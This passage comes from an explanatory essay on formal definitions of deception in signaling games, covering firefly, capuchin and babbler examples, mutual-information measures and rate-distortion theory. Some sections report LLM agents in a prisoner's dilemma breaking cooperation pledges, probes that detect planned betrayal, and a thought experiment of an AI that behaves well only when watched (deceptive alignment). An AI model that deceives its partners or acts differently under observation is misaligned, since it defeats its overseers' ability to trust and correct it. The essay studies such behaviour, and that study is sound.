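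Mutual information is zero when a sender makes the same statement in every state, as in a pooling equilibrium. A car dealer who calls every car sound does this, and if half of his cars are faulty, the naive listener loses 0.74 bits per car on average. But mutual information is also zero for a dealer who says only "good morning" to every customer, and he misleads nobody about the cars. It is also zero for an accurate thermometer in a room whose temperature never changes, since there is no uncertainty for its readings to reduce.

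Even when the receivers are calibrated, a system with more misleading signals can have higher mutual information. In the pooled system of terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females, no signal lowers the probability of the female's actual type, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. In the mixed system, about 15% of females send a signal that lowers the probability of their actual type, but the mutual information is higher, at 1.08 bits.

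### Buyers who hide their preferences

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier attempts to measure deception this way, distinguishes hiding from misleading. It simulates a buyer who walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees the choice and how far away each fruit is, but not how much the buyer likes each one, and then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10. The two distances also add up to 10, and so do the two prices.

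A naive buyer picks whichever fruit is worth more to him after subtracting the distance he has to walk. If he walks eight steps for an apple, the seller can infer that he values apples at 8 or more and charge just under 8. A more sophisticated buyer anticipates this, so when the apple is very close, he takes it even if he much prefers oranges, to get a cheaper orange later. A seller who models this buyer expects the trick and ignores choices of a close apple, so an even more sophisticated buyer can gain little. All of these agents only maximized their own payoffs while modeling the other side, with no reward for deceiving.

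The sophisticated buyer's choices have less mutual information with his preferences, because at short distances he takes the apple whichever fruit he prefers, just as the dealer calls every car sound. Alon and colleagues sometimes call this drop an amount of deception, but they also describe it as "the mere hiding of information". They measure how far the buyer fools the seller by the KL divergence between his actual policy and the one the seller expects. If the seller's prior is correct, this divergence is at least as large as the misreading term in the identity, because it also includes the seller's error about how often the buyer picks each fruit.

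Listeners can also lose by misreading an honest sender. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, a follow-up on the same kind of reasoning, simulates overly cautious agents that come to believe an honest partner is tricking them and do worse as a result. In the two-state example, a listener who is 90% sure that an honest speaker is stating the opposite of the truth loses 2.32 bits per statement, exactly as much as the naive listener loses to the liar.

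### Language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied mutual information to agents that write in ordinary language. Pairs of agents, all copies of Google's open-weight language model Gemma-3-12B, played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. Both scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Random noise reversed a player's chosen action 10% of the time. After choosing an action, an agent could send its opponent one sentence.

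Each agent also had a hidden persona, set by its prompt. Benevolent agents were instructed to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive. Neutral agents had no motive beyond maximizing their own payoff, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent if it served their interest. The researchers ran 15 games for each pairing of personas, sorted the messages into types with text-matching patterns, and calculated the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, given the previous actions.

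| Persona | Mutual information (bits) | Pledges to cooperate that the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.50 | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 1.1% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 | 84% |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues expect the mutual information to approach zero if message and behavior are uncorrelated, "i.e., the agent is lying". But lying and being uncorrelated are different, since the sender who always states the opposite lies in messages that are correlated with its behavior. The deceptive agents did score near zero, but because they made nearly the same promise whatever they did. They pledged cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated.

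Together with the share of broken pledges, these percentages imply that the deceptive agents defected in about four-fifths of rounds. Coding each message only as a pledge or not gives a mutual information of about 0.02 bits between message and action in the same round. The agents were slightly more likely to defect when they had pledged to cooperate. If the same agents had pledged cooperation whenever they defected and never when they cooperated, they would have broken every pledge, and the mutual information would have been about 0.7 bits. That is more than the benevolent agents' 0.50, though the comparison is rough because the published figures take earlier actions into account.

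Predictable behavior also lowers the score. The deceptive agents played much like a player who always defects, and when the next action is nearly certain, no message can reduce the uncertainty much. An agent that announced "I will defect" every round and then did so would score zero despite being honest.

The agent also wrote its message after choosing its action for the current round, whereas the mutual information concerns its action in the next round. An agent that truthfully reports defecting this round may therefore give its opponent no information about the next one. The researchers also counted it as a lie when an agent blamed a deliberate defection on the noise. Such a message misrepresents a past intention, so its effect on predictions of the next action is weak evidence of whether it was a lie.

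Whether lying benefited the deceptive agent depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it tended to leave both players stuck in mutual defection, and in a simulated evolving population whose members could communicate, the deceptive persona died out. The researchers also had groups of four play a game in which each agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution that would stop them growing. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round with communication and 3.76 without. Deceptive agents pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. This game fits the functional definition of deception better because the sender clearly benefits, but the researchers report mutual information only for the prisoner's dilemma.

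The study also tested whether an agent's internal state reveals a planned betrayal. The researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They took the activations from layer 32 of 48, at the point where the agent states its action, in 1,261 rounds where a deceptive agent had pledged cooperation. In most of these rounds the agent had intended to defect, and in the rest it had intended to cooperate but the noise reversed its action. The probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given information from the prompt scored 0.76, and one given the message text scored 0.65. A classifier trained on the words of the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance.

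The perfect score rests on only 25 rounds, out of 1,261, in which the agent intended to cooperate, although the researchers point out that the AUC does not depend on how common each group is. The timing is a bigger problem. The agent was just about to write "Cooperate" or "Defect", so its activations would presumably reveal the choice even if it were honest, and it had not yet written that round's message. The probe therefore shows that the intended action is readable, but not that the agent intends to deceive. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used activations from well before the decisive act to distinguish future honest outcomes from future deceptive ones. Altering those activations also made the agents more honest, which is better evidence that the activations have something to do with the deception.

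### Deceptive alignment and goal drift

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, applies mutual information to an AI system's goals rather than its messages, to distinguish two ways a system can fail to do what people want. In *deceptive alignment*, the system behaves as intended during evaluation so that it can pursue a different goal later. In *goal drift*, the system has acquired the wrong goal and pursues it openly.

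Young illustrates the difference with two imaginary AI gardeners, whose owners both want natural-looking gardens full of native plants. Alpha has come to equate beauty with symmetry and bright color, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and enthusiastically explains why. Beta knows what its owner wants but prefers to save effort, so it grows plain grass, which is the easiest to maintain. It puts in native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass afterward. Only Beta's behavior stops reflecting its goal when someone is watching.

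In Young's notation, A is the agent's goal, B is its behavior, and O is 1 when someone is observing and 0 otherwise. Deceptive alignment implies

I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0),

so behavior says much less about the goal under observation. In pure goal drift the two quantities are about equal, but the mutual information between the human's intended goal and the agent's goal is far below the entropy of the intended goal.

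The proposal works for a suitable population. Suppose half of a large group of gardeners are like Beta and the other half actually like native flowers. Under observation they all plant flowers, so the mutual information between goal and behavior is zero. When nobody is watching, each gardener's goal can be identified from what they plant, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a single agent with one fixed goal always scores zero, because there is no uncertainty about the goal for its behavior to reduce. Alpha and Beta, measured individually, therefore score zero whether or not they are observed. The probabilities could instead represent an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, but the result would then depend on the observer's prior and on assumptions about how an agent with each goal would behave.

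Young also suggests measuring I(B;O|A), the mutual information between behavior and observation given the goal. This can be nonzero for a single agent. If the owner is present half the time, Beta scores 1 bit, but so would a gardener that switches off its mower whenever the owner comes outside, out of consideration. The quantity detects behavior that depends on being observed, whatever the reason.

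The test for goal drift has the same weakness as mutual information between statements and states. Suppose half of all owners want natural gardens and half want formal ones, but training always gives the gardener the opposite preference, so every owner gets the wrong garden. The mutual information between intended and actual goals is still 1 bit, equal to the entropy of the intended goals, so Young's formula gives zero drift.

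So far the proposal rests on the thought experiment. Young also describes an experiment but reports no results from it. A simple agent would collect items in a grid, and one type of item would be valuable to it only when a cue indicates that it is not under evaluation. Researchers would infer the agent's goal from what it has learned to do in that condition, which would partly guarantee that its unobserved behavior matches the goal. Young acknowledges that the goals of language models are not directly accessible, and that estimating the probability of arbitrary text given a goal is "generally intractable".

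### Estimating mutual information from text

Mutual information is difficult to measure from text, even when nobody needs to know the goal. Suppose an agent chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, and sends a differently worded message in each of 100 rounds. If researchers treat each message as a separate signal, each signal occurs with only one action, so the calculated mutual information is about 1 bit, even if the messages have nothing to do with the actions.

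Researchers therefore have to sort messages into categories, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues did. Sorting can discard information but cannot add any. If an agent writes "I'll cooperate, my friend" before defecting and "I'll cooperate" before cooperating, a scheme that counts both as pledges discards the wording that distinguishes the two cases.

Small samples have the opposite effect, because coincidences look like information. For two unrelated variables with k and l categories, the uncorrected estimate from N observations averages roughly (k − 1)(l − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. Five types of message and two actions over 100 rounds give about 0.03 bits, more than the deceptive agents' 0.02, although that study had well over a thousand rounds. The bias grows quickly as the categories become finer. According to *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014), a consistent estimate for two variables with k categories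 each ordinarily takes on the order of k² samples, and the best estimators reduce this only by a logarithmic factor. For a thousand types of message and a thousand possible states, the ordinary requirement is something like a million samples.

Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that is reliable for any distribution cannot exceed the order of ln N when estimated from N samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the equivalent result that the required sample grows exponentially with the mutual information, so certifying 20 bits takes on the order of a million samples. This limit matters for agents that write about many facts at once, but not for an agent that only chooses between cooperating and defecting, because the mutual information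 then cannot exceed 1 bit.

The identity lets researchers estimate mutual information without hand-made categories. They can train a classifier to predict the state from the text, then score its probabilities on new messages. The classifier is a modelled listener, so its average log-score change is a lower bound on the mutual information. Calculating this change requires the entropy of the states, which researchers know if they designed the experiment. A low bound may mean that the messages carry little information, or just that the classifier is poor. Poole and colleagues found that existing bounds of this general kind have either high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large.

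Mutual information also depends on which variable the messages are compared with. Suppose an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect and always announces its intention honestly, but noise reverses one action in ten. Its messages have 1 bit of mutual information with its intention but only 0.53 bits with its action. Likewise, an honestly mistaken agent will score well if the variable is its own belief and badly if the variable is the actual state. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of agents in a sustainability game, defines deception as a discrepancy between an agent's declared intentions and its later private actions. Because this definition uses the ordinary meaning of the declaration, it identifies an agent that always does the opposite of what it announces, which mutual information cannot do. It also classifies as deceptive an agent that made a sincere promise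 and then changed its mind.

The listener who received the messages is more useful for studying deception than a trained classifier. If researchers can elicit her probabilities before and after each message, they can average the changes in her log score without sorting the messages or estimating mutual information. Unlike mutual information, this average can be negative.

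## What separates deception from accidental misleading?

Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator. Sometimes a monkey calls because it mistakenly thinks it has seen one. At other times a subordinate monkey calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and lets the caller get at the food. Both calls make a predator seem more likely when there isn't one, and they could change a listener's log score by the same amount. Artiga and Paternotte discuss both cases and count only the second as deception.

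A measure of accuracy therefore cannot identify deception by itself. A functional definition has to explain, without appealing to intention, why it is no accident that the signal misleads. Philosophers have looked for this explanation in payoffs, in what other senders do, and in the history of the signal.

### Benefit compared with full disclosure

To decide whether the sender benefits at the receiver's expense, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would get if the receiver knew the actual state. Let s be the state, a the act the receiver chooses after the signal, and a* the act he would choose if he knew s. The conditions are then

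sender's payoff(s, a) > sender's payoff(s, a*) and receiver's payoff(s, a) < receiver's payoff(s, a*).

A hungry *Photuris* female's flash meets both conditions, since a male that knew who sent it would stay away. The comparison is also easy because it requires only the payoffs and the receiver's response.

Fallis and Lewis agree that the sender must benefit, but they think full disclosure is the wrong comparison. Their counterexample, Game 2, is a variant of the earlier mating game with only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers. Each cell gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

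| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send signal M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 with probability 1/4. Amphibious females send M1 and M2 with probability 3/8 each, and M3 with probability 1/4. After M1, the female is terrestrial with probability 2/3, so the male goes to dry land, where his average payoff is 6.7, compared with 6 at the beach. After M2, she is certainly amphibious, so he goes to the water. After M3, the two types are equally likely, so he goes to the beach.

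An amphibious female who sends M1 lowers the probability of her type from 1/2 to 1/3, a log-score change of −0.585 bits. She gets 4 and the male gets 0. If he knew her type, he would go to the water, where she would get 0 and he would get 10. Her signal meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception. But she could have got 12 by sending M3, which does not mislead the male, so sending M1 may just be a mistake.

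### Benefit that explains the signal

Fallis and Lewis ask instead whether the sender's benefit would reinforce the signal. One way to find out is the *replicator dynamics*, a simple model of evolution in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less. If p(A) is strategy A's share of the population, U(A) its payoff and U the average payoff, Skyrms gives its rate of change as

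dp(A)/dt = p(A) × (U(A) − U).

In Game 2, the average payoff to amphibious females is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5. Sending M1 yields only 4, so its share changes at a rate of 3/8 × (4 − 4.5) = −0.19. M2's share falls faster, at −1.69, and M3's rises at 1.88. Selection works against the misleading signal even though it yields a higher payoff than disclosure.

This result depends on M3. Suppose M3 did not exist, terrestrial females always sent M1, and amphibious females sent M1 and M2 half the time each. An amphibious female's M1 would still lower the probability of her type from 1/2 to 1/3, and it would still earn her 4 instead of the 0 she would get from disclosure. But amphibious females would now earn only 2 on average, so M1 would spread. Skyrms's comparison has the same result in both versions because it leaves out what else the sender could have done.

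It can also miss signals that selection favors. In another game from Fallis and Lewis, females are again terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, but they have only two signals. Both partners get 10 if a terrestrial female mates on dry land, an amphibious one in the water or an aquatic one on the beach. If an amphibious female mates on dry land, she gets 5 and the male gets nothing. If she mates on the beach, both get 2. At first, terrestrial females send M1 and the others send M2, and males respond to M1 with dry land and to M2 with the beach.

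An amphibious female therefore gets 2 from M2 but would get 5 from M1, so M1 spreads among amphibious females. As long as fewer than half of them send it, M1 lowers the probability of an amphibious female below its initial 1/3. Fallis and Lewis call this deception. Skyrms's test does not count it as deception, because she would get 10 if the male knew her type, even though she has no signal that would tell him.

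The table shows what an amphibious female would earn under four baselines. Sending M1 benefits her if it earns her more than the baseline. In the last row, two-sevenths of the amphibious females in the two-signal game send M1.

| Baseline | Game 2 (M1 earns 4) | Two-signal game (M1 earns 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The male knows her type | 0 | 10 |
| All females send the same signal | 12 | 2 |
| Her best other signal | 12 | 2 |
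| Average for amphibious females | 4.5 | 2.9 |

In both games, full disclosure gives the opposite answer from the other three baselines.

Because a signal misleads only as part of a policy, one can also compare whole policies. The females' policy in Game 2 earns them 8.3 on average. They would earn 6 by always revealing their type and 12 by all sending the same signal, which would reveal nothing. Females would therefore gain by switching to this policy if they had always revealed their type, but lose if they had revealed nothing. Whether M1 is an accident thus depends partly on what the females did before.

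A policy can do worse than full disclosure even when a signal within it benefits the sender. Suppose terrestrial females send M1 80% of the time and M2 otherwise, while amphibious females send each half the time. An amphibious female still gets 4 instead of 0 when she sends M1. But the policy as a whole yields 5.8, less than the 6 from full disclosure, because a terrestrial female gets nothing when she sends M2.

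Fallis and Lewis do not choose a single baseline. They accept that either being part of an equilibrium or growing under the replicator dynamics can explain why a signal persists. They admit they have no necessary and sufficient conditions for the right sort of benefit.

Their definition also requires the sender to benefit from *misleading* the receiver, not just from a signal that happens to mislead, and their examples don't show this. In the mixed system of the three-state game, M1 earns an amphibious female 10, the most she can get, but she also gets 10 in the pooled system, where M1 misleads nobody. In the two-signal game, M1 earns her 5 both before and after it becomes so common that it stops misleading. Game 2 without M3 seems a better example. In that game, a calibrated male goes to dry land only if the probability of an amphibious female is 0.4 or less, and it starts at 0.5, so she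 cannot get her 4 without misleading him.

### Uses that would undermine the signal

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a criterion for deception that leaves out the sender's benefit. Some uses of a signal help keep senders and receivers behaving as they do. He counts a use as deceptive if it is *non-maintaining*, meaning that it would undermine this arrangement if it became more common.

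The courtship game shows why this idea is appealing. Females have a reason to respond to displays because high-quality males perform them. If every low-quality male displayed too, a display would carry no information and females would have no reason to respond. A low-quality male's display works only because most males like him don't display, and lying seems to depend on honesty in much the same way.

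Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test. A sender's use of a signal in a given state is non-maintaining if, as the probability of that use increases, the receiver's present response at some point stops being his best one. They argue that non-maintaining use is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception.

They argue that the condition isn't necessary, using the mixed system, where an amphibious female's M1 misleads the male. The beach would still be his best choice even if amphibious females sent M1 every time. In the two-signal game, too, dry land remains at least as good as any other response to M1, however many amphibious females send it. A receiver can therefore be misled without ever having a reason to change his response.

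The argument against sufficiency uses M2 in the mixed system. An amphibious female who sends M2 raises the probability of her own type from 1/3 to 7/9, so she does not mislead the male. But if amphibious females sent M2 more than 8/9 of the time, he would become confident enough to go to the water instead of the beach. Their use of M2 is therefore honest but non-maintaining.

A defender of Godfrey-Smith has a fairly good reply to this case. The male changes his response to M2 because it has become more informative, whereas females would stop responding to displays because they had become less informative. The criterion could cover only uses that change the receiver's response by making the signal less informative. Fallis and Lewis consider a different restriction, that the receiver must go back to what he would do with no signal. They point out that M2 meets this too, because the male would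 also choose the water with no signal, but that seems to be a coincidence of the payoffs. The reply still doesn't address misleading signals that never undermine anything.

### Departures from normal use

*Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter, 2016) compares how a sender uses a signal with how the rest of the population uses it. Receivers learn what a signal usually indicates, and an individual who uses it differently can take advantage of them. If most people say "I love you" only when they mean it, someone who says it without meaning it relies on expectations that other people created. If everyone used the words as that person does, listeners would have learned what to expect, and on McWhirter's view nobody would be deceiving them.

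A sender *misuses* a signal in some state if the actual state is more probable, and some false state less probable, given the signal from this sender than given the same signal from an average sender. Someone who knew this sender's policy would then be better informed than someone who knew only the average policy. Misuse is deception if it also meets Skyrms's payoff conditions.

In the courtship game, this makes misuse depend on something that females cannot observe and that does not affect their probabilities. If all males follow the same policy, with each low-quality male displaying one time in three, nobody misuses the display. Suppose instead that a third of males display whatever their quality, and the rest display only if they are high quality. For a male in the first group, the probability of low quality given a display is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the population, so his display is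 misuse when he is low quality. In both populations, females see the same number of displays from high-quality males and from low-quality males, and they lose 0.585 bits when a low-quality male displays. Fallis and Lewis make the same objection using a population in which every female follows the mixed system.

Misuse can also be helpful. Suppose M1 normally moves a receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one unusual sender always sends M1 in the first two states and never in the third. When the first state is the true one, this sender's M1 counts as misuse, because anyone who knew its policy would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The receiver knows only the usual policy, yet his log score still improves. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, similarly notes that a sender might depart from normal use because it has found a way to convey more information. McWhirter's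 payoff conditions exclude some of these cases, but they are the same as Skyrms's, so they have the same trouble with Game 2.

In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter finds that his definition allows universal deception in equilibrium. This may be because his standard is an average, and every sender in a population can depart from an average.

Artiga and Paternotte object that McWhirter looks at a population at only one moment. If a mutation suddenly caused many animals to misuse an existing call, the misuse could immediately count as deception under McWhirter's definition, given the right payoffs. Artiga and Paternotte think it is more like a collective error, because the misuse has not spread as a result of its effect on receivers.

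### The function of the signal

Their definition relies on that history. In the 2018 version, something is deceptive if it misinforms and its function is either to cause a misinformative state or to keep the target from acquiring some piece of information. They define a thing's function as the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

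This definition separates the two capuchins. Alarm calls exist because they have warned of real predators often enough, so a mistaken call misinforms without having the function of misinforming. The food thief's call persists because it misinforms. In humans, an intention can supply the function, so a lie told only once can count as deception. The definition also applies to deception without signals. Some passion flowers have structures that look like the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plants. The butterflies avoid the eggs, so selection favored flowers with these structures.

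Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception can acquire a function even if targets quickly evolve to detect it once it becomes common, because a trait can be an adaptation without spreading to a whole population or lasting indefinitely. For example, some male scorpionflies imitate females to obtain the insects that other males offer to their mates, then give the insects to real females. This could not work if all males did it, but there is little doubt that it is an adaptation.

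Birch's stronger objection is that the definition doesn't specify what counts as "misinformative". Under Skyrms's test for misinformation, a sender can count as deceptive for using one signal in several states, even if it has too few signals to do better for the receiver. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte reply by requiring a false representation in the receiver, and they no longer count withholding information as deception. A measure of accuracy such as the log score would also deal with Birch's example.

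The functional account best explains why a mistake is not deception, but it is harder to apply. Skyrms's comparison needs a table of payoffs, whereas a signal's function depends on past selection, learning or someone's intentions. In Game 2, the payoffs alone do not determine whether M1 has the function of misleading males.

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić applies the account to people in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024). He argues that human behavior is deceptive only if its function is to mislead, and that it can have this function even when nobody intends to deceive. Krstić previously defined deception as a kind of manipulation, and in the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) he credits Fallis, Artiga and Paternotte with changing his mind. Elsewhere, he calls the functional analysis the best current theory of deception, partly because there is still no satisfactory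 definition of manipulation.

### Does the receiver have to lose?

Skyrms's definition of deception requires that the receiver be made worse off, though he did not think much depended on this. Fallis and Lewis leave the requirement out for two reasons. First, white lies told to spare someone embarrassment are still deceptive. Second, the purpose of adding a condition to misleading was to explain why the sender sends the signal, and a loss to the receiver does not explain that.

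Researchers often identify deception without measuring any loss to the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterward limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it would be natural to call it deception, though nobody knows whether Nikkie would have gained by attacking.

Artiga and Paternotte also reject the requirement that the deceiver benefit. A person can tell a lie that helps the listener but harms the liar, and an animal's deception might be altruistic in the same way. It might also be spiteful and harm both sides. They imagine ants that mark their own queen with a pheromone that normally identifies intruders, so that the other workers kill her. This would also do some harm to the ants that mark her, but selection could favor it if it helped enough relatives.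 Fallis and Lewis can accept much of this, because they count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender. In 2018, however, Artiga and Paternotte had no real example of altruistic, spiteful or mutually beneficial deception in animals.

Birch found a plausible one in the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups in the Kalahari. Adults make a purring call when they bring food to the nest, and by 14 days old the nestlings associate the call with food. They are more likely to beg when they hear it if they have not eaten recently, and they learn the association faster if researchers play recordings of the call at every feeding. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, including in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings come toward the adult and so move away from the predator.

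By Skyrms's standard this is not deception, even if we drop the requirement that the receiver lose. A fledgling that knew about the predator and did what was best for itself would presumably move away too, so neither bird does better or worse than it would if the fledgling were fully informed. The comparison assumes that a fully informed receiver knows what to do, but the fledglings haven't yet learned to respond to alarm calls as adults do.

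Birch's definition looks at why the receiver responds. A signal sent in a given state is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- It produces some behavior in the receiver.
- The receiver behaves this way because the behavior pays in some *other* state, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it pays in the actual one.
- The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behavior in the actual state, whoever gets them.

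The fledglings approach because approaching has brought them food, so the adults are exploiting a response the young learned in another situation. A signal shared across several states is ambiguous rather than deceptive if the receiver's response evolved because it benefits the receiver in all of those states.

Birch's definition also gives different results from Fallis and Lewis's in their own games. In the mixed system, the beach is worth 8 to the male with either a terrestrial or an amphibious female. An amphibious female's M1 therefore exploits nothing and is not deceptive, even though it makes her actual type less probable. This seems right, since she gains nothing there by misleading the male. In the two-signal game, dry land benefits the male only with terrestrial females. An amphibious female's M1 can therefore be deceptive, and can remain so even after it becomes too common to mislead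 him. If Birch is right, a loss of accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception, and one also has to know how the receiver came to respond as it does.

The babblers' call clearly benefits the receiver, but it may not be altruistic. Biologists don't normally count care for one's own offspring as altruism, so to qualify, the caller would have to be a group member other than a parent, and calling would have to reduce its lifetime reproduction. The call might attract the predator, but nobody has measured this risk. Birch expects such cases to be rare, because the sender must know more than the receiver about both the state and how the receiver should respond. Adults often know more than their young in this way, but Birch finds it hard to imagine elsewhere in nature.

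## Should single signals or the whole channel be judged?

Most of the definitions above classify signals one at a time. Martínez thinks this is a mistake, because signals matter to both players only as a means of determining which acts follow which states. He describes the sender and receiver as jointly building a communication channel. The sender encodes states as signals and the receiver decodes the signals into acts. Together their policies form a *code*, p(a|s), which gives the probability of each act in each state. A code can serve both players well even if Skyrms would call some of its signals deceptive.

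### Rate and distortion

Martínez uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. A compressed music file, for example, loses some of the sound but takes up less space. The theory needs a *distortion measure*, a number for how bad it is to turn a particular input into a particular output. In a signaling game, one can get this number from a player's payoffs:

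d(s, a) = (highest payoff − payoff(s, a)) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

The player's best possible outcome then has a distortion of 0, and the worst has a distortion of 1.

The *rate* of a code is I(S;A), the mutual information between states and acts. The rate-distortion function R(δ) is the lowest rate of any code whose average distortion is at most δ:

R(δ) = min I(S;A), over all p(a|s) with Σ p(s) p(a|s) d(s, a) ≤ δ.

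This depends only on the prior and the payoffs, so one can calculate it before either player has adopted a policy, whereas Skyrms's measures require the sender's policy.

The simplest example is a Lewis game with three equally likely states, in which both players get 1 if the receiver chooses the right act for the state and 0 otherwise. Average distortion is then the probability of a wrong act. With no signal, the receiver can do no better than always choosing the same act, which is wrong two times in three, so R(2/3) = 0. Never being wrong takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers players whose hands tremble, so that each of the two wrong acts occurs with probability δ/2. Their mutual information gives the rest of the curve:

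R(δ) = log₂ 3 − (1 − δ) log₂ (1/(1 − δ)) − δ log₂ (2/δ).

An error rate of one in three requires only 0.33 bits, while an error rate of one in ten requires 1.02. Eliminating the remaining errors therefore takes more than a third of the 1.58 bits.

The lowest error rate a channel of a given capacity allows also depends on whether the sender can encode many states together. Suppose the sender has two signals, which can carry 1 bit per state. If it signals about each state separately, the receiver will be wrong at least one time in three. Encoding long sequences of states together can reduce this to about one time in ten. Fireflies presumably don't do this, so an animal may need a channel with a capacity greater than R(δ).

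The curve also does not guarantee that players will find the best code. In simulations that Martínez cites, just under 5% of populations playing this game never reached zero distortion, although both sides would have gained from it.

### A fair code with a misleading signal

When interests differ, each player has a separate distortion measure, and the function has two targets, δₛ for the sender and δᵣ for the receiver:

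R(δₛ, δᵣ) = min I(S;A), over all codes that meet both targets.

The idea comes from Richard Blahut, who in 1972 considered reproducing data for two users with different applications. There was more follow-up work than Martínez suggests; he thought there was hardly any. *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (2019) lists several studies of coding for more than one distortion measure. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (2023) credits Akyol and colleagues with characterizing the equilibria of a sender-receiver game by their rate and distortion.

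Martínez applies the function to Skyrms's game with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. In every efficient code, aquatic females mate in the water. Terrestrial females mate on dry land or the beach, and amphibious females in the water or on the beach. In both cases, mating on the beach gives the female 8 more and the male 2 less than the alternative. The efficient codes therefore form a straight line between the best one for females and the best one for males.

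| Code | Females' average payoff | Males' average payoff | Distortion (females, males) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for females | 10 | 8.67 | (0, 0.133) |
| Equal distortion | 8.93 | 8.93 | (0.107, 0.107) |
| Midpoint | 7.33 | 9.33 | (0.267, 0.067) |
| Best for males | 4.67 | 10 | (0.533, 0) |

In the first code, the pooled system, terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal. In the last, amphibious and aquatic females share a signal, and the male never goes to the beach. Both codes have a rate of 0.92 bits.

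Martínez concentrates on the midpoint, which needs only 0.74 bits. In his version, terrestrial females mate on the beach 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. The simplest way to do this is with one signal for each act. The signal for the beach then changes the male's probabilities to (0.7, 0.3, 0), the shift that is misleading under all three scoring rules when the female is amphibious. The probability of her actual type falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The payoffs are the same as when she sends M1 in the pooled system, so her signal also meets Skyrms's conditions for deception.

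Martínez accepts that the signal is deceptive but disputes that the female is manipulating the male, since the code as a whole balances their interests. He argues that if the female can manipulate the male by withholding information, then the male can manipulate her by withholding acts. The code that is best for males is a mirror image of the one that is best for females, so one should describe both as manipulation or neither.

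This seems right about manipulation, at least in this game, but "fair" is ambiguous here. Martínez says that both players get exactly the same from the midpoint, but females get 7.33 and males 9.33. The players are instead equally far from their own best and worst payoffs on the line. The code with equal distortion does give both players 8.93, but only because their payoffs have the same range. Adding a fourth place to mate, which nobody ever used and where a female would get −10, would halve every female distortion in the table and move the point of equal distortion to payoffs of 8.22 for females and 9.11 for males.

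The midpoint also doesn't require a misleading signal. Davis describes a compromise in which females sometimes reveal whether they are terrestrial or amphibious and otherwise send a signal that both types share. If they do each half the time, and aquatic females have their own signal, the average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33. The shared signal changes the male's probabilities to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the other signals identify the female's type, so no signal makes him less accurate. The rate is 0.79 bits instead of 0.74, so the misleading signal's only benefit is that it uses 0.05 bits less channel capacity.

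Neither version of the midpoint is an equilibrium, because an amphibious female who is supposed to send the male to the water would get 2 for doing so and could get 10 by sending the signal for the beach. Martínez acknowledges that only the two ends of the line are equilibria. *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2020) shows how much such results depend on who can commit to a policy. It solves a general sender-receiver problem for players who cooperate, for a sender who commits first, for a receiver who commits first, and for players who cannot commit. In the mating game, females who could commit first would get the code that is best for them, and males could get theirs by committing never to go to the beach. The line of compromises assumes cooperation. If both players could see a coin toss and played one equilibrium on heads and the other on tails, the midpoint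 would be stable, and again no signal would mislead.

Martínez's example therefore shows that misleading signals can occur in an arrangement that exploits nobody. The signals are still just as inaccurate. In his version of the midpoint, the male has a worse idea of the female's type after one encounter in ten than he had before it.

### What a good channel can hide

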